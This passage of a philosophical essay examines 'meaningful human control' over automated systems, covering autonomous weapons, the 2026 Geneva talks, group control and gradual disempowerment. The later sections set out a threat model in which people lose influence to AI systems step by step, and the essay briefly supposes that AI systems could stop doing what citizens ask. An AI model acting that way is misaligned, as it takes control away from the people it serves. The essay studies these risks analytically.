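The last case is unclear because of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write about a similar one. They imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and they hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. They are right that someone can control a machine and do wrong with it. But the condition is about the *relevant moral* reasons, and the lives of people nearby are surely relevant. It would be simpler to say that the case meets the tracing condition and fails the tracking one. The maker of the car is to blame because the car does not respond to a reason it should respond to.

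### Whose control, and over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" can refer to many things. If "meaningful" describes the control, it rules out an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If it describes the human, it rules out a child in the driver's seat, or someone with no medical training who checks a program's reading of X-rays. It can also refer to matters that people want humans to decide, such as what makes a good life. The human might be a designer, an operator, a government or someone the system affects. They might control the data the system learns from, what it does, or where anyone may use it. A city that bans automated cars from its old centre has a kind of control that neither the passenger nor the manufacturer has.

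"Reasons" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a person's motives or the relevant facts. Suppose the passenger asks for the airport because she believes her flight leaves at six, but the airline has cancelled it. She has a motive to go to the airport, although given the facts she should stay at home. Responding to motives cannot be enough for responsibility, since even a hypnotised person acts on motives of some sort. But a car that silently refused to leave would hardly be under her control either. A better car would tell her about the cancellation and let her decide.

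The ambiguity does little harm if people say which human, which outcome and which reasons they mean. They have to do the same when they use Dennett's and Shepherd's definitions. The ambiguity matters more in a treaty, because governments can agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what it requires of a particular machine.

### When the reasons do not settle it

Even when everybody agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour a single action. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". Suppose one route home is four minutes quicker and the other wakes fewer people. Perhaps neither is better overall, but they need not be equally good. If they were, making the quick route another minute quicker would make it the better one, but it might still not be better.

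Kozlovski argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. The car must take one of the two routes, but the human reasons don't favour either one. If someone asks the responsible engineer why the car didn't go the other way, she may have no good answer.

For a single trip, it may not matter which of the two remaining routes the car takes, since tracking still excludes all the bad ones. The choice matters more for a fleet. Suppose its cars make a million trips a day, and the reasons don't settle the route in 5% of them. If the software always chooses the quicker route in those cases, it sends 50,000 trips a day past the houses with more sleeping people, although nobody decided that it should. Some reasons also apply only to the fleet, such as sharing the noise fairly among streets. So people may need to control the rule for such cases even when they have no reason to control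 any one of them.

Kozlovski also notes that the account deliberately leaves open how much understanding tracing requires, so that it can suit different machines. It may be enough to know how a system typically behaves, or someone may need to understand its inner logic. In a case he takes from Baum and colleagues, a manager named Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, because an accredited program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and has good grounds to trust it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he lacks the necessary knowledge.

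The person who used a gate to keep a whirlpool at the right width needed to know only how the whirlpool typically behaved, because she could measure its width and correct it. Herbert never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. Without that feedback, he would need to know much more about how the program works.

### Weapons that nobody is watching

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, asking for such control over "individual attacks". Wood (2026) regards this requirement as a disguised ban. It would rule out any weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch, and existing missile defences, which often fire without anyone's approval. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon even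 if nobody supervises it once it is in use.

In one of his arguments, Wood imagines having a smart thermostat that keeps his office at whatever temperature feels like 72 degrees Fahrenheit to him. When he puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room. A colleague who might fall ill in the cold is coming for a meeting, but Wood has forgotten to allow for this. The thermostat doesn't track his moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood says the thermostat is still under his control and the failure is his own.

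Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracking is a condition on the whole system, including Wood. If he could have changed the setting when he learned of the visit, the system was able to respond to the colleague's needs. But Wood adds that control would remain even if he could change the setting only early in the morning. The same reply works if he knew about the visit the day before, but if the colleague rings at noon, neither Wood nor the thermostat can respond until the next day. The disagreement is therefore about what may change between a person's last chance to act and the machine's action.

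Wood's proposal for weapons mostly aims to limit such changes. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it near farms only at night, when the farmers are indoors. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that the policy loop is what matters for control.

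The longer the weapon stays active, the more outdated the commander's knowledge of the area becomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that a tractor enters the area, independent of what happened in earlier hours. The chance that at least one enters is 1% if the weapon is active for an hour, 21% for a day, and 52% for three days, even though the weapon and its rules stay the same. Wood accepts that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place. He also excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch, and assumes that users are trying to obey the law.

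His other main example is less convincing. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun but not over where the bullets land, and is using that control with gross negligence. The shooter does control the gun, but people who worry about autonomous weapons are worried about who gets hit, and he has hardly any control over that. He is responsible for the deaths because he knew the danger and fired anyway, not because he controlled whom he killed.

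Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Wood that a person can be in control from far away and long before the event, but they doubt that official procedures are enough. Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's rules for choosing targets remain in control of a weapon even if no person takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that a commander can follow the rules without understanding the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, has listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including how accurate it is, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, and how well they are trained. A busy general could approve all of these points without being able to judge them.

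### What states agreed in Geneva

In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to do so. According to the legal news site Jurist, they gave a group of government experts a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss government calls the mandate a significant step forward, and a news report in which campaigners call it the lowest common denominator.

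The 2025 version of the experts' draft, as Wood quotes it, uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. The draft also requires that the effects of these weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using them, and that the weapons operate under a responsible chain of command. These requirements resemble tracing.

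The wording may have changed since. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the 128 countries agreed in September on a text defining the weapons, but had not published it when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the older phrase, for example in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement during the November conference.

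The term "context-appropriate" leaves the main question open. Governments could accept it whether they want a person to approve every shot or only want a commander to set the area, the hours and the type of target. Only the first policy would require a person to approve firing on a farmer who drives a tractor into the area after the weapon's launch.

The conference also shows how much a group's control depends on its rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can prevent a mandate and only all 128 together can ensure one. A tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that most governments wanted more than they got, though Jurist describes some of the 98 as only open to negotiating. A two-thirds rule would require 86 votes, so if all 98 belong to the convention and had voted in favour, they would have controlled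 whether treaty negotiations began, without any government changing its opinion.

### Can a group control what none of its members controls?

Suppose a board of five directors decides by majority vote whether to close a factory. No director can ensure that it closes or prevent it from closing, because the other four can outvote her. Any three directors voting together can do either. In Garrabrant's sense, the board controls whether the factory closes and no single director does.

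Chin and colleagues list four things that any controller, whether a person or a group, needs: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals fit together well enough.

A group can have plenty of power and still fail the first requirement. Suppose three directors must choose which of three factories to close. The first director's order of preference for closure is North, South, East. The second's is South, East, North, and the third's is East, North, South. Whichever factory they choose, two of the three would rather close a different one. If they vote on two factories and then compare the winner with the third, they always close the factory left until last. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore controls the result, even if that person cannot vote.

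The last requirement can also fail when every member is in full control of their own part. Suppose 40 delivery drivers leave a depot each morning. The ring road always takes 40 minutes, and the bridge takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each driver who uses it. If every driver takes the quicker road, about 30 use the bridge and everyone takes 40 minutes. If only 15 used it, they would take 25 minutes and the others would still take 40, for an average of about 34. A driver who gives up the bridge on his own saves the other 29 a minute each, but his own trip still takes 40 minutes. The drivers can reach the lower average by agreeing on a rota, but none of them can reach it alone.

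This is why Chin and colleagues say that control is always relative to who has it and to the level of the goal. A driver whose truck breaks down has lost control of his route, but the company may send another truck and still deliver the parcels on time. On the crowded bridge, by contrast, each driver controls his own truck, but nobody controls the average delivery time.

### Losing influence one step at a time

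A similar pattern might affect whole societies. In a 2025 paper summarised by Chin and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their civilisation through many small changes, without an AI system ever seizing power. This is now called gradual disempowerment. Incentives could independently lead the economy, culture and states away from what people want. People might end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

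This could happen even while every local control works. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from wage taxes. Every year, firms hand a tenth of the remaining human work to AI systems, and taxes on the firms' profits make up for the lost wage taxes. Wage taxes fall to 28% of revenue after ten years and to 10% after twenty. At first, citizens who stopped work in protest could deprive the government of most of its revenue, but after twenty years they could withhold only about a tenth. Throughout this time, every AI system does what its firm asks, and every firm can switch its own systems off.

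A firm that switched them off would pay more for the same work and lose customers to its rivals, much like the driver who gives up the bridge. A law could make all the firms switch them off together. But the citizens would have to get that law from a government that depends on them less each year.

Governments have reasons besides money to listen to their citizens. Norway became rich from oil, which needs few workers, and remained a democracy. But its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, and oil did not replace its civil servants, journalists and soldiers. Norway shows that the decline is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about a country where AI takes over most kinds of work at once.

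Whether such citizens have lost control depends on what they still want to do. Chin and colleagues also describe work by Bales (2024), who separates three ways AI systems could disempower people. The systems could exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get desirable things, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. If AI systems also come to make most of the government's important decisions in the tax example, citizens who are still well fed and free to do as they like suffer only the third kind of loss. The systems have so far done what these citizens ask, but they could stop.

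Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include measuring how much influence people have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. In the tax example, the finance ministry watches total revenue, which stays steady, so it would have to measure the share that comes from wages to see that anything had changed.

### Steering what nobody understands

One reply to these worries is that institutions have always steered systems that no one understands. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a pilot who checks an aircraft before take-off relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, and cannot repeat all their work. A central bank that raises interest rates does not know which families will put off buying a car. It watches inflation and can raise rates again if prices are still rising too fast.

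Even humanity as a whole has sometimes kept control without anyone following all the details. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Nobody could track every refrigerator and spray can, but the total amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere has been falling since the 1990s. No country could have achieved that alone. Scientists could measure the gases, factories could make substitutes, and the damage was slow enough for governments to act in time. It is harder to see how these conditions would hold for autonomous weapons, which countries have held talks on for more than ten years and are already using.

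Institutions also fail like the drivers on the bridge. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks planned to limit their losses by selling assets if prices fell. Any one bank could have done this alone, but when many tried to sell at once, prices fell much further and the plan failed.

So far, institutions have also been staffed almost entirely by people. A clerk who receives an absurd instruction may question it, a soldier may refuse to fire, and an official may warn a journalist. They respond to reasons that nobody wrote into the rules, so the institution can track those reasons even if its leaders never considered them. If an AI system replaces the clerk and carries out every instruction perfectly, the leaders gain control over the office, but the public may lose some control over the leaders. A system that questioned bad instructions could preserve this check, but somebody would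 have to decide which instructions it should question.
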